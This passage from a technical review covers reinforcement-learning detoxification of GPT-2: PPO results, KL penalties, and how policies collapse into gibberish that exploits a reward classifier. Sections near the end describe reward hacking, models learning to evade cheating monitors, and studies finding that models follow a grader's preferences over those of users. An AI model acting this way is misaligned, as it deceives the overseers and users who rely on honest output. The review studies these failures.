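Another reading is possible, because the first version defines the target words as "ground truth", which normally means text from the corpus. On that reading, the classifier only determines how strongly the model trains on a human-written sentence after a given prompt. This isn't a policy gradient either, since nothing lowers the probability of the text that the classifier flagged as toxic.

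Perhaps the code included a minus sign that is missing from the equations. The extra training may also have contributed to the improvement, because none of the four models compared on science fiction had the same extra training without the penalty. The crowd-workers' verdicts are decent evidence that the models improved, but much weaker evidence that a policy gradient caused the improvement.

### Faal and colleagues: PPO on GPT-2

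Faal and colleagues used an objective with the correct sign. They trained on 150,000 or 200,000 samples (the paper gives both figures) at a learning rate of 0.000011. For the test, they held back 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts and generated 20 continuations for each. They scored these with Perspective rather than the classifier that supplied the reward, but the two are not fully independent because both were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

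On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17 and toxicity probability from 0.70 to 0.04. On non-toxic prompts, they fell from 0.36 to 0.12 and from 0.23 to 0.005. Toxicity probability is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 20. If all toxic prompts carried the same risk, the share of single continuations that were toxic would have fallen from about 6% to 0.2%.

The comparison with other methods is less convincing. DAPT came second, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.49 on toxic prompts. DExperts scored 0.68, worse than untreated GPT-2, and on non-toxic prompts it hardly differed from GPT-2. Lu and colleagues, however, report that DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.53 to 0.31. Faal and colleagues probably compared their policy with a copy of DExperts that worked poorly. PPO may well still be the better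 method, because the PPO baseline that Lu and colleagues ran for Quark reached 0.22.

Faal and colleagues designed their classifier to be fair to groups that are often abused. They tested the trained policy on BOLD, a set of harmless prompts from Wikipedia about people of different genders, ethnic groups and religions.

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 → 0.02 | 71 → 78 |
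| Men | 0.43 → 0.02 | 73 → 76 |
| European Americans | 0.37 → 0.02 | 84 → 83 |
| African Americans | 0.45 → 0.02 | 83 → 78 |
| Asian Americans | 0.37 → 0.03 | 81 → 79 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 → 0.02 | 81 → 74 |
| Religions | 0.45 → 0.02 | 71 → 95 |

The gap between women and men, 9 percentage points in the original GPT-2, almost disappeared. Small differences remained. Prompts about Asian Americans now had almost twice the toxicity probability of prompts about European Americans (3.4% against 1.8%), though the two had been equal before fine-tuning.

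Perplexity stayed within about 10% of its starting value for every group of people but rose by a third for religions. The religious prompts covered seven belief systems in only 639 sentences. Faal and colleagues concede that the text no longer resembled existing writing, but they do not explain why perplexity rose more for religions.

None of this shows that the identity labels in the classifier's training helped, because Faal and colleagues did not train a second policy against the plain BERT classifier and compare the two on BOLD. Low scores are also weak evidence that the policy still writes about the people in the prompt. The original GPT-2 continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with "sex, drug use and violence", and the trained policy continued it with "the film itself, the studio and the remaining key players". The second continuation is an improvement, but a policy that turned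 every such prompt into business news would score just as well.

### Why PPO had a bad reputation

PPO in its usual form keeps up to four networks loaded: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the scorer. A copy of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 takes about half a gigabyte at standard precision, so four fit easily on a research GPU, and memory was not the main difficulty at this scale. A single copy of a six-billion-parameter model takes 24 gigabytes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also lists repeated sampling among PPO's main computational demands, and this applies to small models too.

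Researchers worried more about instability. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected that the size of the vocabulary caused it. GPT-2 chooses among some 50,000 tokens at each position, orders of magnitude more options than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed to handle. Their variant of PPO, NLPO, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, and it trained more stably than PPO in their tests.

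In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued instead that updates are rarely extreme, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. They fine-tuned Llama and Pythia models, much larger than the GPT-2 used here, against reward models trained on human preferences. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. The simplest policy gradient beat PPO in every pairing of model and dataset, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher.

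Clipping had helped on the seven simulated robot tasks where Schulman and colleagues tested it. They scaled scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best run 1, and PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. But those policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model that already writes English needs to change less. Ramamurthy and colleagues had left REINFORCE out of their comparison because earlier research had found PPO strictly superior. Given Ahmadian and colleagues' results, REINFORCE would probably have worked as well in the toxicity experiments, although nobody compared the two methods on GPT-2 with a toxicity reward.

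Some of the trouble with PPO came from how it was implemented. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) lists more than 20 details that can affect a run. One concerns dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. With dropout on, the same sentence gets a different probability each time the program computes it. PPO's probability ratios then differ from 1 before any training, and the measured drift from the reference model becomes unreliable. A researcher who overlooked this could easily conclude that PPO itself was unstable.

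### Ready-made tools

Ramamurthy and colleagues also blamed the lack of open software, and released a library called RL4LMs. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which Hugging Face now maintains, became the library routinely used for this purpose. An early demonstration, Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Each step used 256 reviews, and training took about two hours on one GPU.

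The previous section described the reward and choice of prompts in Hugging Face's later detoxification tutorial. The developers chose the remaining settings by trial and error. Longer prompts led the model to write more toxic text, so they settled on prompts of 10 to 15 tokens. Larger batches made training smoother and improved the results. The biggest models collapsed easily if the learning rate was too high.

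GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, was made to fit on one 40-gigabyte GPU by storing each weight in two bytes instead of four. The lower layers were also frozen, so the policy and the reference model could share them. This saves memory but leaves less of the network free to learn.

For the test they gave each model 400 toxic Wikipedia comments and scored the next 30 tokens:

| Model | Mean toxicity before | After | Reduction |
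|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

The scores vary so widely between samples that the result for GPT-J could be due to chance. Hugging Face's developers suspected that they had frozen too many layers and used batches that were too small. By default, the scoring tool uses the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. The table therefore shows that training raised the reward, at least in the two smaller models, but it doesn't show how readers would judge the text.

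In an older edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, the same program worked with any reward, whether it came from a handwritten rule, an automatic metric or a model of human preferences. Switching between them took a few lines of code. The current edition requires the reward model to be a neural network, so using a web service like Perspective now takes extra work. PPO has also moved to the library's experimental section. According to the documentation, users should watch the average ratio during training, which should stay near 1. A value such as 2 or 0.1 means that the updates are too drastic.

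## What a model does when only the classifier score counts

Most researchers who trained GPT-2 against a classifier reduced the reward whenever the policy drifted from the reference model. Without that penalty, training maximizes only the classifier score, and the highest-scoring text is seldom good.

### Why the best policy writes a single text

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy trained only to maximise the average reward of its text does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Any probability it gives to a lower-scoring text reduces the average.

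Here are three invented continuations of "The dog next door", with one minus the toxicity score as the reward:

| Continuation | Probability before training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "barked at the postman again." | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| "bit the idiot who lives upstairs." | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| "thank you thank you thank you" | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The average reward starts at 0.72. If training removed the insult and kept the other two lines in the same proportion to each other, the average would be 0.960, which would satisfy most people. But the maximum is 0.99, and the policy reaches it only by writing "thank you thank you thank you" every time. That line makes no sense after the prompt, but this doesn't lower the reward, which measures only toxicity.

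This training reduces toxicity much faster than it damages the text. Under the softmax rule from the first section, the average push on a text's weight is its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. At the start, the push is +0.170 for the sentence about the postman. Once the insult is gone, the push on the thank-you line is 0.014 × (0.99 − 0.960), or about 0.0004, which is about 400 times weaker. A short run can therefore make text less toxic with little visible damage, while a much longer run ruins it.

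A better classifier would not prevent this collapse. If a perfect classifier gave its top score to the sentence about the postman, the best policy would write that sentence every time. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat collapse as a separate problem from a badly chosen reward, and from a failure to try enough different texts in training. They consider the objection that a translator or summariser needs only the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The objection hardly applies to a program that continues stories or conversations, since there is no one right continuation.

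When several texts tie for the top score, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way. With the hard labels that Peng and colleagues used, every harmless sentence earns the same reward. A policy that dropped the insults and otherwise wrote like GPT-2 and a policy that wrote the same harmless sentence forever would both maximize the reward, so the objective does not favor the first. With a continuous score, exact ties are rare, and a difference in the third decimal place can determine which text is optimal.

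### A sentiment classifier in place of human judges

Ziegler and colleagues showed this in 2019, although their classifier measured sentiment rather than toxicity. To test their method on a reward they knew exactly, they replaced the human judges with a small transformer they had trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. The reward was the transformer's log-odds that a text was positive. The policy was a GPT-2 model they had first fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 more.

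In some runs the policy trained directly on the classifier's score. In others, a simulated judge picked whichever continuation the classifier scored higher, and a reward model learned from those choices. Between 20,000 and 60,000 choices were enough for the second method to do nearly as well as the first.

When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty for drift, the policy wrote gibberish. They print two samples for each of three excerpts, about a woman in love, a quarrel over someone's clothes, and an aircraft that exploded, and all six samples are the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The mean classifier score was about +8.0, which corresponds to odds of nearly 3,000 to 1 that the text is positive.

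They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many different texts. They aimed for 30 nats per 24-token continuation, or 1.25 nats per token, which is as much variety as an even choice among three or four tokens at every step. The samples became more varied, but they were still gibberish and still scored about +8.0. They all contain the words "Love this ride", and most contain the name Liam for no obvious reason.

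The entropy bonus therefore partly addressed the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, in which a model writes the same string every time, but it did not address the classifier's mistake of scoring gibberish highly. The classifier was trained on reviews that people wrote, where "love" and "easily" probably do suggest a satisfied customer, and nothing in those reviews would have taught it that a heap of such words is not a review. Entropy measures only how widely a policy spreads its probability, and there are far more ways to write nonsense than English, so the bonus gave the model no reason to prefer English.

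### How far the result applies to toxicity

A model can exploit a toxicity classifier in the same way, because the classifier was also trained on human comments and its score doesn't require text to make sense. In one respect the problem is worse than with a sentiment classifier, which makes an error when it rates "easily easily easily" as a glowing review. The phrase is inoffensive, so a low toxicity score is correct, and no amount of retraining on toxicity labels would remove the model's incentive to produce it.

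A toxicity reward probably pushes a model towards gibberish less than a sentiment reward does, though. A passage has to contain something positive to count as positive, but most ordinary writing is already non-toxic, so a policy rewarded with one minus the toxicity score starts near the maximum and can gain little by writing strangely. The sentiment reward was a log-odds, which has no maximum, and using log-odds for toxicity removes some of this protection.

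The toxicity experiments in the previous section don't settle what a model does when only the classifier score counts. Faal and colleagues penalised drift throughout. Peng and colleagues did not, but they froze most of the attention weights, and their published loss is not a policy gradient. The sentiment result is good evidence that a classifier can reward nonsense and that a policy can learn to produce it, but poor evidence of how soon that would happen with a toxicity reward.

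### A sign error

Ziegler and colleagues also report a bug from their work with human judges. While reorganising their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated lowest.

Training maximises r − β · drift, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from ordinary English. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −r + β · drift, which rewards drift and would normally produce incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. From the brief account, the two reversals apparently cancelled for that term and left −r − β · drift. The policy was therefore trained to produce the worst-rated text that still read like natural language.

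The instructions told the judges to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, but the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line, so that a judge who sees such output can halt the run.

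The same mistake is easy to make with a toxicity classifier, whose output is high for toxic text. If a programmer forgets to subtract it from one, training rewards abuse, and the logged reward climbs as it would in a correct run. With a fixed classifier, no human judge is reading the outputs who could stop the run. A working drift penalty makes the problem worse because it keeps the abuse fluent. The simplest precaution is to print some samples during training and read them.

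### What the failures look like in the text

A reader of the output might notice gibberish, one safe phrase repeated, or topics that have gone missing. The reader might also find toxic text that the classifier had passed as harmless. The evidence for these four failures is uneven:

| What the reader sees | With a toxicity reward | With other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Only a milder loss of fluency: perplexity rose by 23% in Wu and colleagues' whole-text run | The unpenalised sentiment run |
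| One phrase repeated | Hugging Face's largest models collapsed easily at high learning rates | The same string after every excerpt in the sentiment run |
| Missing topics | A hint: Faal and colleagues' policy turned a sentence about two Asian girls into film-business news | No clear case in these experiments |
| Text the classifier misreads | A hint: for Peng and colleagues' mixed comments, the classifier saw a drop of 13 points and people saw 4 | Models that learn to cheat in ways an automatic monitor misses |

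The clearest examples of gibberish and repetition therefore come from rewards other than toxicity. Korbak and colleagues list earlier reports of models losing fluency or variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue, code generation and bias reduction. In dialogue, repetition can mean that a chatbot keeps asking the same question (see the dialogue models below). Repetition is harder to catch than gibberish because it can lower perplexity, so researchers also have to compare outputs from different prompts.

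Topics can disappear from a model's output even if the classifier makes no errors. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test on a toy policy, a table of probabilities. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action and did not depend on a second trait. The trait still became more common when it tended to occur with the quality, and less common when it tended to occur without it.

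Mentions of a minority group can be such a trait. Suppose that, as in the Civil Comments dataset, 28% of a policy's texts that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all its texts. Suppose also that a faultless classifier gives every toxic text a reward of 0 and every harmless one a reward of 1. Texts with a mention would earn 0.72 on average and texts in general 0.92, so training would probably make mentions rarer at first. Once the toxic mentions were gone, a faultless classifier would have no further effect on the harmless ones, but a real classifier that overrates their toxicity would keep suppressing them.

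Text that the classifier misreads is the hardest failure to detect, because the score can't reveal it and someone has to read the output, as in the human audits described later. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that fool them, and that a policy in training can exploit these. Developers now face the same difficulty with monitors, programs that check for cheating during reinforcement learning and deduct reward when they find it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the deduction can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works well early in training may no longer detect the cheating by the end.

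One alternative leaves the reward unchanged and confines what the model learns from flagged samples to a separate set of weights, which the developer removes after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitor had not detected.

### Models that aim to please the grader

The GPT-2 policy that wrote "easily easily easily" had no knowledge of the classifier. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this sort of reward hacking, in which unintended behaviour happens to score well, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to notice misbehaviour, and its output then shows none of the four signs.

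In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduced a test for reward-seeking. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and the users or developers prefer another. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. If, for example, the first copy writes the first style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users' or developers'. They applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended far more than the early version's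 on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One possible explanation is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, which works through a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for describing quantitatively how training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the diversity hypothesis is right, the toxicity experiments would have given reward-seeking little advantage even in a model capable of it, because they trained GPT-2 on one narrow task with one reward.

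## Keeping the model close to its starting point with a KL penalty

The penalty for drift that Ziegler and colleagues left out of their gibberish run, and that Faal and colleagues used throughout, is a deduction from the reward. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to continuation y after prompt x, and ρ(y|x) the reference model's probability for it. The penalised reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

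The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If training has made a sentence 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 off the sentence's reward. A sentence that has become less likely gets a bonus. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is its KL divergence from the reference model, so training maximises the average reward minus β times that divergence.

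The logarithm for a text is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so programs for preference training tend to calculate the penalty for each token and add the reward at the end of the text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. PPO can subtract the penalty from the reward, as in the formula above, while GRPO, a newer relative of PPO, includes it as a separate term in the training objective. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the two methods.

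### The best policy under the penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. With one, the best policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The terms ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

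J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is the reference model with every text's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose that the reference model continues a prompt with a rude text (probability 0.60, reward 0.20), a polite one (0.39, reward 0.90) or gibberish (0.01, reward 0.99). The formula gives these policies:

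| β | Rude | Polite | Gibberish | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.558 | 0.016 | 0.60 | 0.06 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.939 | 0.059 | 0.90 | 0.92 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 4.56 nats |

With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 1, the policy's output is still rude 43% of the time. At 0.1, the policy does roughly what a developer would want, although gibberish has become six times as common. At 0.01, almost all of its output is gibberish.

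The ratio of gibberish to polite text is (0.01/0.39) × e^(0.09/β), where 0.09 is the gap between their rewards. This ratio exceeds the original 1 to 39 at any β and passes 1 when β falls below 0.09 / ln 39, or about 0.025. Even if the original probability of gibberish were one in a million, it would still overtake the polite text at a β of about 0.007. The penalty therefore delays exploitation of the classifier but does not prevent it. A researcher who keeps lowering β to remove the last toxic outputs will eventually make gibberish more likely than polite text.

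*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how, as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward texts among those the reference model could have generated. That restriction excludes very little, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

### What the penalty was for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. One is that it acts as an entropy bonus, which becomes visible when the term is split in two:

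−β KL(π‖ρ) = β × (entropy of π) + β × (average of ln ρ over the policy's texts).

A run with only an entropy bonus produced varied gibberish. The other term in the KL penalty favours English because it rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

The penalty also keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid. This is a good reason to use the penalty when the reward model was trained on people's judgments of the reference model's own output, as Ziegler and colleagues' was. Faal and colleagues give the same reason for using it with their toxicity classifier, but it is weaker there because that classifier was never trained on GPT-2's output.

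Finally, the penalty helped define the task. The judges assessed whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. A toxicity classifier does not measure coherence, so training against one also relies on the KL term for this, and changing β changes what the policy is supposed to do.

### Aiming for a fixed distance

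Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose the distance and let β vary. The program measures the KL divergence and applies

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ),  new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e).

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 13, the relative error is 0.3. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, say from 0.100 to 0.102. If the measured divergence were 9 nats, β would fall by 1%. Because no step changes β by more than 2%, β takes at least about 35 steps to double or halve.

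The experiments with human judges used a KL target of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. For summaries, they used a constant β instead of a target, set to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Faal and colleagues started with a β of 0.1, set a target of 18 nats and limited each step to 1%.

If a policy writes only a fraction f of the texts the reference model would write, and keeps their relative proportions, its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln f. In that case, 6 nats correspond to selecting one text in 400, 10 nats to one in 22,000, and 18 nats to one in 66 million.

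Detoxification needs far less divergence than that. By the rough estimate in the section on policy gradients, about 6% of GPT-2's continuations of toxic prompts were toxic. Removing all of them and leaving the rest in proportion would produce a divergence of −ln 0.94, or 0.06 nats, about a three-hundredth of Faal and colleagues' target. They call the target a maximum tolerance, but the controller adjusts β to move the divergence toward it. While the divergence is well below 18 nats, β shrinks with every step, which weakens the penalty for drifting. This would continue even after the policy had stopped writing insults, and may have contributed to the rise in perplexity on prompts about religions.

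### Reward against distance

With the sentiment classifier as the reward, Ziegler and colleagues could also estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence from the reference model. They sampled many continuations from that model, weighted each by e^(r/β), and repeated this for a range of β. For the small GPT-2, the estimated maximum rises with the KL divergence. Policies trained with PPO on two million continuations scored well below it, but longer training closed most of the gap.

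The estimate is practical only for small distances. At 10 nats, the relevant texts may be as rare as one sample in 22,000, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance. The trained policies kept gaining reward beyond that range, but their text became less natural.

Average reward rises more slowly as the KL divergence grows. If the rewards of the reference model's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the formula for π* implies a gain in average reward of σ √(2 KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic found reward to be roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence throughout a preference training run, and that their own theory does not yet explain this. The normal-distribution calculation would explain it for optimal policies but not for policies partway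 through training.

Neither curve indicates the best place to stop, since the height is the score itself and not the quality of the text.

### The penalised objective as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then e^r is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A program could sample from π* without any training by generating texts from the reference model and discarding each with the probability that it is offensive.

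Treating the three rewards in the toy example as such probabilities gives 25% rude, 73% polite and 2% gibberish text. A lower β raises the probabilities to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, this is like requiring every text to pass ten independent checks. The polite text passes all ten 35% of the time and the gibberish 90% of the time, and gibberish makes up 6% of what remains. At β = 0.01, there are 100 checks, and 99.7% of the remaining text is gibberish. The checks are not really independent, because the same classifier carries out all of them, so a low β counts one judgment many times.

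Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from training the policy to match it. A policy can then fail because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it. They also argue that reinforcement learning contributes little to the method's success, since maximising reward without a KL term produces a degenerate policy, while other ways of minimising a KL divergence work well.

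Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SuperHF* with seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models and a reward model. Instead of using PPO, they sampled several answers to each prompt and applied ordinary fine-tuning, with a KL penalty, to the one the reward model scored highest. Reward rose in 85% of these runs but in only 15% of the PPO runs, and the loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs. The penalty lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs had become. Policy gradients are therefore unnecessary, at least with a reward model, but how much worse they are is less certain because PPO is so sensitive to details of implementation.

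The Bayesian interpretation is little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues admit. It also fits poorly with the adaptive controller, because changing β changes the target distribution.

### Choosing the target distribution first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already built a method around a target distribution. It works in three steps:

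1. The researcher states a constraint. It can apply to every text ("contains the word *restaurant*") or to the collection as a whole ("half of the biographies are about women").
2. Of all the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the method selects the one closest to the original model in KL divergence. For a rule about every text, this is the original model with the forbidden texts removed and the others scaled up. For a share, it is ρ(y) e^(λφ(y)), rescaled, where φ marks the texts in question and λ is set to produce the desired share.
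3. Training draws samples, weights each by its target probability divided by the probability of drawing it, and makes the heavily weighted ones more likely.

In the toy example, a rule against rude text would leave 97.5% polite text and 2.5% gibberish. The gibberish's slightly better score doesn't make it more common relative to polite text, because the rule only passes or rejects each text.

Khalifa and colleagues compared this method with PPO and a KL penalty on 17 constraints: nine single words, four word lists and four classifier labels, such as "very positive". PPO satisfied the constraints slightly more often, but its output was less varied and its training much less stable. For "very positive", 4,418 of 10,000 PPO samples were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and another 3,560 were a similar slogan.

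This collapse happened despite the penalty, and the formula for π* shows that training failed to reach its target. The reward was 1 for every text that satisfied the constraint, so the best policy would have kept all such texts in their original proportions, and surely 44% of GPT-2's very positive texts do not thank readers for supporting journalism. The penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, which do not include texts that the policy no longer writes.

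Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, examined how much the direction of the divergence matters. They trained GPT-2 towards the same target with four different measures of distance. One is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and another is the measure used by Khalifa and colleagues, which averages over the target's texts instead of the policy's. In a test with a sentiment classifier and a β of 0.1, the version equivalent to reinforcement learning got the highest sentiment scores, but it moved furthest from the original model and its texts had little variety. Across their tasks, the measure that averages over the target's texts tended to give more variety and lower scores. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, gave the best balance between scores and variety. The differences persisted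 from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Khalifa and colleagues' constraints covered social bias but not toxicity. They used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, of which only 7% were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. When they set targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, the results were 75% and 29%. Go and colleagues tried to equalise *regard*, a classifier's score for how favourably a sentence portrays a group. Training raised the average score for text about Muslims from 68% to 80% of the score for text about Christians.

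The method missed its targets by a wide margin in these tests, but a reward that scores each text separately could not express such targets at all, because a goal like making half of the biographies about women applies to the whole set. In a toxicity experiment, a constraint of this kind could keep the share of texts that mention gay people at its original level, and so counteract the disappearance of topics described in the previous section.

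### When a small distance is no protection

The toy example shows a penalty failing when β is too low. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail even when the policy stays very close to the reference model. The paper models the reward as a text's true worth plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero, but their text is worth no more than the reference model's.

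Suppose that the reference model's texts score above t with a probability of 1/t², and that a policy raises this to 1/t but otherwise stays the same. If t is large, the average reward rises by more than 1, since the policy earns at least t with a probability of 1/t. The KL divergence is at most (1/t) ln t, which is about 0.05 nats for a t of 100 and less than 0.001 for a t of 10,000. The policy can therefore get the same benefit with a smaller KL divergence by exploiting the reward less often but for higher scores. With a lighter tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same change produces a KL divergence of nearly 1 nat however large t is.

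This failure cannot happen when the reward is one minus the toxicity score, because that reward never exceeds 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules the failure out. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they don't offer the same guarantee, though an unbounded score need not have a heavy tail. A bounded reward prevents only this failure. In the toy example, the gibberish took over with a reward of 0.99.

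Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. The researchers then searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

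If errors are light-tailed and independent of a text's true worth, another theorem implies that weakening the penalty steadily improves the text. But in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), the policy got worse by the true standard once it moved past a certain distance from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent. In the toy example, too, the text that nobody wants gets the highest score. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself account for the success of preference training.

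### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

From 2025, several teams dropped the penalty when training models to reason at length before answering. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among the projects without it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and also reported substantial gains. When Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty, the divergence soon dropped towards zero and the model's results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stopped improving.

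*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning, and the penalty works against that. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 if it does not. This rule is much harder to exploit than a classifier because nonsense text rarely ends in the correct answer. Recipes like this rely on a reward that can be checked, whereas Ziegler and colleagues relied on keeping the model close to the reference model.

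Later results are mixed even for rewards of this kind. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better performance with no KL term. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the term easily led to collapse, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. *SpatialThinker* (2025), also on spatial reasoning, reports the best results with a β of 0.01. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned to reason faster but did worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it forgot some of what it knew.

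A weak penalty does not always help either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on a model's own certainty, which are easy to exploit. A β of 0.005 moderated a small model's collapse but did not stop it. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a model could collapse onto a few shortcuts with little KL penalty if the reference model already used them. This is unsurprising under the −ln f rule, since a policy limited to 5% of the reference model's repertoire is only 3 nats away from it. In the same paper, a β of 1 kept training stable only by preventing progress.

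Some developers now update the reference model during training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program periodically replaces it with the current policy, so the penalty limits sudden changes but allows large ones over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in tests with a reward model, such resets worked better than keeping β constant or gradually lowering it.

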